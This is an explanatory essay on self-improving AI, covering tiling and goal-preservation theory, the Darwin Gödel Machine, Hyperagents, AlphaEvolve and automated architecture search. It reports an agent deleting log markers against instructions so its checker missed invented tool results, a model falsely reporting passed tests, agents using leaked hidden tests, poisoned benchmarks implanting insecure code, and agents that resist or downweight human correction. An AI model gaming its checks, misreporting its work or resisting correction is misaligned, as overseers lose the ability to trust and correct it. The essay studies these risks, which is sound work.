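The agent can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms if T can prove those axioms reliable. But that successor could only trust one with still weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before, even though the process is meant to produce ever more capable systems.

The Löbian obstacle doesn't block every rewrite. A machine that speeds up one calculation may be able to show that the old and new versions give the same answers, without deciding whether all their future proofs are true. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can consider its successor very likely to be right without proving it.

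Even if probabilistic agents escape the obstacle, that doesn't show their trust is justified, and Armstrong didn't show that they would tile. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. They use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. These results advance the theory, but they apply to idealized agents, and a developer can't use them to certify a neural network.

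### Would a rational agent keep its goals?

Trust in a successor also depends on what the successor will try to do. In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals when it changes itself. The system is more likely to achieve its present goal if its future versions pursue it too. An agent that wants to cure a disease would reject a rewrite that made it want to collect stamps, because fewer people would be cured.

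The Gödel machine behaves this way by design, because it can replace its utility function only if the replacement is provably better according to the old one. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar result for agents that don't search for proofs, assuming they modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) identifies the conditions under which the argument holds. In its model, each action affects the world and also selects the program or utility function that the agent will use next. An agent protects its goals if it judges future outcomes by its present utility function and foresees how a change to itself will affect its later behaviour. If either condition is missing, the protection can fail.

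Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. Suppose it has 100 games left and expects to win 50. It can choose between two rewrites. One would improve its search for good moves and raise its wins to 60. The other would use the bug, leaving it with no reason to play well, and it would win only 5 games.

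| How the agent judges a rewrite | No rewrite | Better search | Utility always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, foreseeing the change in its play | 50 | 60 | 5 |
| By whatever goal it will have afterwards | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| By its present goal, assuming it will play as before | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Everitt and colleagues call the agents in the three rows, from top to bottom, realistic, hedonistic and ignorant. The realistic agent chooses the better search and leaves its goal alone. The hedonistic agent exploits the bug because its future self will give every game full marks. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep receiving those marks. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the rewrites, so it might make either one or damage itself by accident.

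Everitt and colleagues prove that every program a realistic agent switches to will still choose the best actions according to the original utility function. Hibbard shows only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, a weaker result that holds even for ignorant agents.

The proof assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly and knows what each modification would do. Real models fall well short of this. The 9-billion-weight Qwen model concluded that its edits were useless or harmful and submitted them anyway, which no agent in the table would do. The proof also doesn't cover tampering outside the agent. A realistic chess player would keep its utility function but might still hack the chess program so that it reports a win.

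Goal preservation also has a drawback for the people in charge, because if they gave the agent the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent meant to learn its goal gradually may rewrite itself to stop learning, since its present goal gives it no reason to want a different one later. It may also remove a tendency to explore that its designers built in, if exploring lowers its expected score. Omohundro's argument therefore gives some reason to expect a very capable agent to keep its goals, whether or not they are good.

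### When improvements outrun the evidence

An agent can keep its goal and still lose the ability to learn reliably. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) analyzes agents that change the set of patterns they can represent. A larger set lets an agent fit its data more closely, but a close fit is then weaker evidence that the agent has learned anything.

Suppose a program sorts points on a line into red and blue by the sign of a polynomial. With a straight-line formula, a₀ + a₁x, the colour can change at most once along the line, so the program can match any colouring of two points but can't match red, blue, red. Adding an x² term allows another change of colour, so the program can match any colouring of three points. The VC dimension is the largest number of points for which some arrangement lets the program match every colouring. Here it is the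 polynomial's degree plus one.

Suppose the program now gets ten examples and can raise the degree whenever this improves its score. At degree nine it can match all ten colours perfectly, even if someone chose them by tossing a coin. Its perfect score may therefore be no evidence that it can predict the colour of an eleventh point. Wang, Dorchen and Jin call this the utility–learning tension, meaning that changes that raise an agent's utility, here its score, can destroy the conditions for reliable learning.

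Their main theorem is about the set of all predictors the agent could reach under its own rule for accepting changes. If this set has a finite VC dimension, then enough data will, with high probability, bring the agent close to the best predictor in the set, whatever the source of the data. If the dimension is infinite, no amount of data can guarantee this for every source. Capping the dimension of each version's set separately isn't enough, because the sets combined can still have infinite dimension.

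The proposed safeguard, called Two-Gate, accepts a change only if it passes both parts of a test:

- **Validation gate:** error on separate validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity gate:** the new version must stay within a set of predictors, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K.

The number ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any predictor in the set, and τ is the real improvement required. Suppose ε is 2 percentage points, τ is 1 point and the present version has a measured error of 20%. The new version must then have a measured error of 15% or lower. The old version's true error could be as low as 18% and the new one's as high as 17%, so true error falls by at least 1 point, provided that neither gap exceeds ε. This guarantee also limits how many changes the agent can accept. If its true error starts at 20% and the best predictor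 in the set has a true error of 10%, it can accept at most ten.

The cap matters because ε grows with capacity. Up to a constant, it is:

ε ≈ √((K + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For a network with billions of weights, K can be so large that ε exceeds 100% and no change can pass. A short list of permitted edits would lower ε, but the gate would still be strict. With 1,000 candidates fixed in advance and 490 test problems, ε is about 10 points at 95% confidence by a standard calculation. Qwen's best edit gained 6.6 points, so it would fail. The paired test that Fan and colleagues used is more sensitive, but it doesn't protect against every bad choice in a large set.

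Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn far better than such worst-case bounds predict. Their theorem shows when a guarantee is available, so a network beyond the boundary won't necessarily fail. The paper reports no experiments, and its guarantees assume that new data comes from the same source as the old. The proof that an agent's capacity will grow past every limit also makes the strong assumptions that a capacity-raising change is always available and that the agent's utility directly rewards extra capacity. Without those assumptions, a badly designed acceptance test could allow unlimited growth but wouldn't make it inevitable.

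*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), a later position paper, applies the same concern to human correction. It describes a learner that receives both task rewards and corrections from people, and gradually edits its update rule to give the corrections less weight. The learner keeps improving at its task while the same correction changes it less and less. Unlike Everitt's realistic agent, which resists correction to protect its goal, this learner could become hard to correct just by removing whatever slows its progress.

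Two-Gate can't prevent this if the agent is free to rewrite the gates. Its designers say that either the gates must stay fixed, something outside the agent must enforce them, or every change to them must pass an equally strict check. They don't claim to have solved the resulting regress, in which each check needs another to protect it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a working system named after Schmidhuber's design, replaces the proof with benchmark tests.

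## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own program and tests each new version on programming tasks. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose to test each change rather than prove that it helps, because a new tool might suit one model and confuse another, and the only way to find out is to try it.

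The agent is a language model with frozen weights inside a Python scaffold, which the agent can rewrite. In the main experiment, the model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first scaffold was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another that could only display or overwrite a whole file.

### One round of self-editing

The system keeps an archive of every working agent it has produced. In each round, a program picks a parent from the archive at random, with the odds proportional to this weight:

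w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent has solved and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children has a weight of 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the log of a task the parent failed, along with the parent's code and the task's hidden tests. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer. The parent edits its own code to carry out the request, which produces a child.

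The program tests the child on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on another 140 if it is among the best so far. The score mainly determines how often an agent becomes a parent. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Unlike a Gödel machine, the system keeps these weaker versions, because a later change may build on them. Two ancestors of its best agent had scored lower than their own parents.

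### What the agents gained

The researchers used two benchmarks: SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems that people reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, which consists mostly of single-file exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds on SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The gain on the whole benchmark is the better estimate of the improvement, because the top scorer among dozens of agents on a small set of tasks probably owes part of its score to luck.

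The SWE-bench figures are now mainly of historical interest. They come from SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had checked for unsolvable tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of its problems in training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited had tests that reject correct solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. The first and best agents used the same model and faced the same tests, so the improvement between them is more informative than the final score. However, the 200 tasks came from only three software projects, with about three quarters of the tasks from the web framework Django.

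Testing each agent on the benchmark it had not evolved on gives better evidence of general improvement. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

Most of the inventions were practical. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file and replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest. One new version checked its own work and tried again, up to three times, if it had changed nothing or only test files. Others made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which took part in the research, suggests that such systems could soon outperform agents designed by hand. On the same 200 tasks, this one roughly matched the best openly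 available hand-made agent that the benchmark's organisers had verified, which scored 51.0%.

### Did self-modification make the difference?

The researchers also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The scores below are for the tasks used in the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, so each new working agent replaces the last | 23.0% | 14.0% |
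| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without the archive, one bad edit could spoil all later versions, and the system made almost no progress. When the first agent made all the edits, SWE-bench performance still rose by 19 points, so most of the full system's 30-point gain didn't depend on agents getting better at editing agents. The other 11 points are evidence of recursive self-improvement, since the improved agents seem to have made better edits. About 51% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent did all the editing.

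This is stronger evidence of recursion than Fan and colleagues' experiments provide, because their model started every session from its original weights. But it's still limited, because the SWE-bench comparison appears to rest on one run of each version, though three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7%. Both versions had the same number of rounds, but on SWE-bench the full system took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version without self-modification. The comparison therefore doesn't show which would do better for the same money.

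### An agent that defeated its own test

In an experiment on a different problem, Zhang and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context grew long, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one case, it reported that six software tests had passed when it hadn't run any of them.

The researchers ran the system for 150 rounds to see if it could fix this. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code added special markers to the log. A checking program searched the model's own text for those markers, since finding them there would mean the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points by avoiding invented results and using real tools.

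One agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had tried approaches such as deleting a claimed result when no tool had run. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications but still invented results. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checking program could not detect the invented results.

A comment in the edited code describes the change as using a structured format instead of text markers. A reviewer could easily have taken it for routine tidying. The edit doesn't show that the model meant to cheat, and the system would have rewarded it either way.

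This kind of gaming was more common when the researchers didn't hide the checking program from the agent. In this case they had hidden it, but the agent could still game it because the program relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. Keeping an acceptance test outside the agent, as the designers of Two-Gate recommend, therefore doesn't protect the test if the agent controls the evidence it uses.

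### Why an acceptance test becomes a target

An acceptance test measures a proxy for what the designers want. An edit can raise the score by improving the agent or by exploiting the gap between the proxy and the goal, and a search that selects edits by score alone can't separate the two kinds of edit. Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

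A longer search makes this more likely. If each proposed edit has a 1% chance of disabling a check, the chance that at least one of 150 independent proposals does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. If disabling the check gives a perfect score while a real improvement adds a few points, the search will rank the bad edit first. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that safeguards become something to optimise when they are part of the code an agent can change.

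Cheating was also possible in the main experiments, because o1 was given the hidden tests before it suggested improvements. The researchers instructed it to propose only general improvements, and they found no sign of memorised answers when they read the logs and edits.

A later security study, *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026), found that the Polyglot set-up left the hidden tests and reference solutions in the version history of the files it gave to agents. In the study's trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found and used them. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same leak, although the older models in the original experiments may never have exploited it. Anyone repeating the work with a newer model would have to fix the leak first. Otherwise, the score could rise only because the agent had become better at finding the answers.

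### Hyperagents: editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it comes up with improvements. The instructions to o1 are fixed, and people wrote them for coding. The design also relies on agents getting better at editing themselves as they get better at their task. That is reasonable when the task is programming, since editing themselves is programming too, but an agent that learned to write better poems wouldn't become better at changing its own code.

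*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent changes the program, including itself. The meta agent can see earlier versions and their scores, and it decides what to change without a separate model to diagnose failures. The archive remains, and the language models are still frozen.

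On Polyglot, where the original system had an advantage, hyperagents made similar progress, from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The researchers then tried two other fields together. In paper review, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In robotics, it wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot during reinforcement learning. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, but in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores over five runs, on tests the agents hadn't used for practice.

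| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine that people adapted to each field | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

In paper review, the first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning to use that format. Hyperagents did about as well as the hand-adapted system without anyone having to adapt them, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant in either field.

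To help make further improvements, the meta agents wrote code to track scores across generations and kept notes for later versions. According to one note, accuracy in paper review had fallen from 61% to 52% and the agent was now accepting 94% of papers because of an overcorrection in the previous version. The next edit made the criteria for rejection stricter. These notes matter more than the one about a vegetarian guest because they affect how the system changes itself.

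### Did the improvements carry over to a new field?

To find out whether the meta agents had learned something general, Zhang and colleagues moved them to a field they hadn't worked in, marking solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems. They froze each meta agent, gave it 50 rounds to produce better task agents, and measured:

improvement = best new agent's test score − starting agent's test score

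The program picked the best agent on separate validation problems, so it couldn't just choose whichever happened to do well on the test.

The first meta agent had a median improvement of 0. Hyperagents from the paper-review and robotics runs improved the score by 0.63. Most of this gain came from the meta agent, since moving it alone improved the score by 0.62, while moving the task agent alone improved it by 0.10. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine brought no benefit.

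The ability to make improvements therefore carried over, but the starting agents again scored zero because of a formatting failure, so some of the 0.63 came from producing a readable mark.

A longer test makes the result look more modest. The researchers let hyperagents edit both of their parts for 200 rounds. Those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience seems to have helped the system improve sooner, without clearly raising the level it reached. This isn't enough to show that improvements compound, and Zhang and colleagues write that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating progress.

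The system could also build on good human work. Starting from an existing program for marking maths solutions, it raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. This gain is smaller than those that began at zero, but it is a better guide to what self-editing might add to an already well-developed system.

### Poisoned benchmarks

An agent that improves itself against a benchmark also depends on whoever wrote the benchmark. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that could keep putting a hidden flaw into programs even after someone had cleaned up the compiler's source code. Roesner and Kohno asked whether self-editing agents could pass on a flaw in a similar way. In September 2026, they reported that a malicious benchmark could teach agents an insecure habit that lasted after the benchmark was gone.

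Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and a third system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, evolved on the poisoned benchmark and were then tested on ordinary programming tasks that gave no reason to write insecure code. Hyperagents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 disabled a standard check on a website's identity in all 30 of their answers, in both runs. Without that check, an attacker could impersonate the site. Agents that had evolved on a clean version of the benchmark never disabled it.

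The Self-Improving Coding Agent was just as vulnerable, even though three AI reviewers examined each proposed change. The reviewers approved the harmful instructions because those instructions raised the score.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to affect. The attack worked only after the researchers changed the prompt that asks for general improvements, and then only with one of the three models they tried. The original prompt seems to have protected it by discouraging changes that suited a particular benchmark, although the system's designers hadn't written the prompt for security.

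The researchers then let affected agents from each system continue evolving on clean tasks. The agents still wrote insecure code in at least 28 of 30 answers. Insecure code can still complete an ordinary task, so scoring agents on task completion doesn't favor those without the flaw. A general security benchmark didn't remove the flaw either. Only a benchmark designed to counter this specific flaw made a large difference, and only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction completely. A developer who didn't know about the flaw would have trouble designing such a benchmark.

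These were demonstrations on research systems, and the poisoned benchmarks contained only tasks meant to induce the flaw. Roesner and Kohno don't know whether a few bad tasks in a large benchmark would have the same effect. They also found that several other kinds of flaw didn't take hold. Still, the experiments show that a self-editing agent can pass its acceptance test, keep improving and remain unsafe for many generations. Related experiments have shown that agents can also stop refusing harmful requests as they adapt, even without an attacker.

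### The limit set by a fixed model

All of these agents depend on a model they can't change. A better scaffold can help the model find the right file, recover from a mistake or choose among several attempts, but it doesn't give the model new skills the way training can. Extra attempts can make up for some weaknesses, but they use more computation.

How much a scaffold helps depends on the model. When Zhang and colleagues ran the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the scaffold that had evolved on SWE-bench, its score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. The scaffold that had evolved on Polyglot more than doubled o3-mini's score on that benchmark, but raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only from 35.6% to 36.8%. The researchers cite both results as evidence that the improvements transfer between models, but the second suggests that much of the Polyglot scaffold made up for weaknesses particular to o3-mini. They acknowledge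 that better models may make some scaffolding unnecessary, but argue that harder tasks will still need tools and memory.

The model also limits the quality of the edits. Roesner and Kohno tried to run Hyperagents on three openly available models, including the powerful DeepSeek V4 Pro, and got only empty or broken changes. They cite other work from 2026 suggesting that self-modifying agents may be adapting to their benchmarks more than improving.

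*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes later systems that change other parts of the process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the success of all of an agent's descendants, and Live-SWE-agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. Both may find better scaffolds, but neither updates the model itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future agent could rewrite its own training script and use it to update its model. They left this out of their experiments because training is expensive.

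## AI systems that redesign architectures and training code

An agent can rewrite its scaffold between tasks because the scaffold and the model only exchange text. A model's architecture includes the number of layers, their width, what each one calculates and how they connect. It is much harder to change because training fits the weights to one particular architecture.

A model's architecture affects how much computation it needs to run as well as what it can learn. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights. The model uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because a router inside the network selects which blocks to run.

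### Why a trained model can't simply change shape

A simple network might have one input, a middle layer of two units and one output. The first unit multiplies the input by 1 and the second multiplies it by 2. The output is the second unit's value plus three times the first's. For an input of 2, the units hold 2 and 4, so the output is 1×4 + 3×2 = 10.

Widening the middle layer to three units adds one weight leading into the new unit and another leading out, neither of which has been trained. If they start at random values of 1 and 5, the new unit holds 2 and adds 10 to the output, doubling it to 20. Removing the second unit instead would lower the output to 6. In both cases the surviving weights are unchanged, but they were trained to work in a layer of two units.

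In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a list of activations that the next layer reads, so changing the length of that list changes the shape of nearly every table of weights. Replacing attention with a different kind of layer is even harder, since the old weights may not correspond to anything in the new calculation.

There is a partial exception, called function-preserving growth, in which the larger network starts out computing exactly what the smaller one did. In the example, the third unit can be a copy of the second, with each copy contributing half as much to the output:

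3×2 + 0.5×4 + 0.5×4 = 10

This works for every input because the two copies always hold the same number. A program can also add a whole layer that at first passes its input through unchanged.

Growing a network this way adds room for learning, but until it is trained further, the larger network gives the same answers and uses more computation. Copies with equal shares would receive identical gradient steps and stay identical, so the program adds a little noise or splits the contribution unevenly, such as 0.3 and 0.7. The method enlarges a design but doesn't replace it. A really different architecture usually requires training a new network from random weights, which produces a successor and leaves the model that proposed the design unchanged.

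### From a menu of layers to designs written as code

Automated design is older than large language models. In neural architecture search, which Zoph and Le described in 2017, one network generates the layout of another. A program trains the second network and measures its accuracy on validation data, which serves as the reward for training the first network by reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues list this method alongside evolutionary and gradient-based search methods.

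People decide in advance which networks an architecture search can find. If they allow three filter sizes and four widths for each of ten layers, there are 12¹⁰ possible networks, or about 62 billion. None of them contains an attention layer, because the options don't include one.

A language model can write a new design as ordinary code, so it isn't limited to a predefined set of options. It can use an idea from a paper, connect layers in a new way, or change the training procedure along with the architecture. People still choose the test used to select designs.

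### How AlphaEvolve improved the training of Gemini

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then picks an earlier version from its database and puts it in a prompt with other versions and their scores. A Gemini model proposes replacements for particular lines, the scoring function runs the result, and the database stores promising versions for later rounds.

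The system used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it runs tests that need little computing before those that need more. Scoring one candidate can take around 100 hours of computing, whereas an earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, needed tests that finished within 20 minutes on one processor.

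The paper illustrates the method with a small image classifier. The proposed edit replaces the classifier's three blocks of layers with six and switches to a training rule that also shrinks the weights slightly. This is architecture search without a fixed list of options to choose from, but the example only shows what such an edit looks like.

AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training by improving a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large tables of numbers by cutting them into tiles, and the fastest tile size depends on the shape of the tables and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing the size. The researchers collected table shapes from real use, then used half of them to search for the rule and the other half to test it. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the one experts had written,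 which shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

Those two figures imply that the kernel had accounted for only about 5% of training time, so no improvement to it could have saved more than that.

AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. It sped up an attention kernel by 32% and removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, although other design software independently found the same circuit simplification.

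Novikov and colleagues describe the kernel result as Gemini optimizing its own training process. That is fair if "Gemini" means the model family, since the savings went to later models. The new rule for tile sizes changed how fast the chip multiplies, but not what it calculates.

People chose the kernel, wrote the scoring function and put the winning code into use. Writing a good scoring function can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which constraints and scores would steer it towards valid results.

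### What 1% per generation adds up to

Suppose every generation of Gemini found a way to cut the next one's training time by 1%. After n generations, the remaining share of the original time would be:

0.99ⁿ

After ten generations, training would take 90.4% as long as at the start. Halving the training time would take 69 generations, or about 34 years at two generations a year. If shorter training also made each generation arrive 1% sooner, the halving would still take about 25 years.

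AlphaEvolve could work on many parts of the training code at once, so 1% may be too low. If each generation cut training time by 10%, training time would halve in seven generations. That would be worth a great deal of money to Google, but the rate would still be constant, and an intelligence explosion in Good's sense requires the rate itself to rise. If the saving doubled each generation, from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, five generations would cut training time by 28%, compared with just under 5% if the saving stayed at 1%.

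For the savings to grow like that, each new Gemini would have to be much better at finding them. Some evidence supports part of this loop, because AlphaEvolve did better on a matrix multiplication problem with its usual mix of models than with a small model alone. But a faster kernel shortens Gemini's training without making it a better programmer. Google could use the saved time for more training, but 1% more would make little difference. The easiest savings also tend to be found first, which leaves harder ones for later models.

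Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say the feedback loop takes months. As a more direct route, they suggest training the next base model to reproduce what the current one achieves with AlphaEvolve's help. That could improve the model's ability as well as its cost, but they hadn't yet done it.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. It also reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers while improving the model's quality. A gain that large suggests much more room for improvement in code that specialists haven't already tuned heavily. Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training, where the remaining gains are probably harder to find.

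### ASI-Arch and its 106 designs

ASI-Arch, a 2025 project from the research group GAIR Lab, searched for new forms of linear attention, which takes less computation than ordinary attention. One language model reads earlier results and the research literature and proposes a change to the architecture, and another writes the training code. The system then trains the new network and uses the result to guide later proposals.

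*ASI-Arch*, a project page by co-author Weixian Xu, reports 1,773 autonomous experiments that took more than 20,000 hours of GPU time and produced 106 state-of-the-art architectures. It also claims the first scaling law for automated scientific breakthroughs. The paper's title calls the result an "AlphaGo moment", a reference to the program that beat the world's best Go players.

The forum post *asi arch does this hold up* accepts that the engineering is real but rejects the comparison. It calls the system "a very fast, very expensive grad-student simulator", closer to an assembly line than to a new kind of mind. The post is one reader's opinion and does not try to repeat the experiments.

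The number of winning designs is hard to interpret because some may have won by luck. If all 1,773 designs were exactly as good as the existing one, and luck alone gave each a 5% chance of scoring higher, about 89 would look like improvements. Twice as many experiments would produce about 177, so the count would rise with more computing even if no design were better, and that rise would look like a scaling law. The real comparisons may have been much less noisy, and retesting the winners on new data would expose most of the lucky ones.

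Wang and colleagues warn about selection effects in any program that repeatedly tests designs on the same validation data. In their framework, adding depth or width is riskier than changing the learning-rate schedule because it can raise the network's capacity.

"State of the art" here means only better than other linear-attention designs. A new design could be the best of these and still not be a good replacement for the architecture of a leading language model.

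### What agents changed in 2026

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes agents that could edit the training code of NanoChat-D12, a small language model with 12 layers. The agents raised the model's score on the CORE benchmark from 0.1618 to 0.2244, a gain of 39%.

Much of the improvement came from speed. In the original model, most attention layers covered only a short stretch of preceding text. The agents found that with a long window, every layer could use a faster attention program. With the time this saved, they trained on more text. One increase in training text added 0.0334 to the score, more than half of the total gain of 0.0626. Near the end, the agents added a component after the output layer. As in function-preserving growth, it started at zero, so it had no effect at first. It eventually added 0.0003 to the score.

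An agent in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) reached a different conclusion about attention while tuning a model with 81 million weights, recommending four short-window layers for every long one. Both results could be right, because the models, training code and time limits differed. The agent also noted that nine layers beat eight or ten, and that more training steps beat a larger model "for this compute budget". Lessons like these may apply only to the set-up that produced them.

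Many of the edits change settings rather than architecture. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) includes a proposal by Claude 4.5 Sonnet for a small language model called nanoGPT. The proposal holds the learning rate constant for the first 30.45% of training and changes another setting 59.65% of the way through. A human researcher would be suspicious of such exact numbers because they may suit one training run better than training in general.

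Other agents work on post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's first long training run. This lets them work on larger models without paying to repeat that run. In *Athanor* (2026), four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight GPUs, try to improve a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. They can use public data but get no research advice from people or help from a stronger teacher model.

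*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) shows why one score isn't enough to judge such work. Its agents try to improve a model over several rounds without seeing the final tests. In one set of results, a Claude Opus 5 agent raised the model's score by 5.5 points in coding and 1.4 in medicine, but lowered it by 6.7 in maths and 1.8 each in science and finance. The model's average fell by 0.7, although an acceptance test that covered only coding would have shown a clear improvement.

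*AutoTrainess* (2026) found that even powerful agents struggle to manage training. Its agent did well on a post-training benchmark because it had a special interface to the training tools, inspired by the experience and ready-made tools that human engineers rely on. People have partly moved from running experiments themselves to building the environment in which agents run them.

People also have to stop agents from taking shortcuts. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) sets an agent the task of training a 124-million-weight model to a given error in fewer than 3,325 steps. The rules forbid changing the data, the batch size or the architecture, or simply lowering the planned number of steps. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a research agent that rewrote its own code. Its rate of gaming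 the score on separate tasks fell from 55% to 32% without any direct pressure to reduce it.

### Why a small experiment can pick the wrong design

An architecture that outperforms another in a small model can do worse in a large one. Suppose design A has an error of 4.00 in a small test, and each tenfold increase in computing lowers its error by 10%. Design B starts at 3.90, but each tenfold increase lowers its error by only 9%. After three such increases, A's error is about 2.92 and B's is about 2.94, so the small test would have favored the design that does worse at scale.

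| Computing used | Error of design A | Error of design B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap test | 4.00 | 3.90 |
| 10 times as much | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| 100 times as much | 3.24 | 3.23 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.92 | 2.94 |

A search that stopped at 100 times the original computing would wrongly choose B. ASI-Arch's experiments averaged about 11 GPU-hours each, so a single run at the next step, with 1,000 times as much computing, would take about 11,000 GPU-hours, more than half of the project's total. That run would also take much longer to finish, delaying every later idea that depended on its result.

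Real training can take far more than 1,000 times as much computing as a research experiment. The model in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* has 81 million weights and was trained on about 360 million tokens. Training a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes nearly 300,000 times as much computing, if computing grows in proportion to both weights and tokens.

According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), competing architectures can score so similarly in academic comparisons that researchers can't tell whether the designs are equally good or the experiment is too crude to separate them. This can happen even in well-funded comparisons that train models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. The paper proposes artificial training tasks that reveal differences in reasoning and knowledge in models with fewer than 100 million weights.

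Checking whether those differences persist in large models still requires large experiments. The researchers trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion weights and up to 2 trillion tokens each. They tuned the learning rate for every model, since any new design would look good against a badly tuned baseline. In the subtitle, "Canon Layers at Scale where Synthetic Pretraining Resonates in Reality", they claim that small tests can predict large results, at least for Canon layers, a component they had proposed because of results on the artificial tasks. If that holds more widely, agents could test many designs with little compute and reserve large runs for a few. The large runs would remain necessary because the agents would have a strong incentive to find designs that suit only the artificial tasks.

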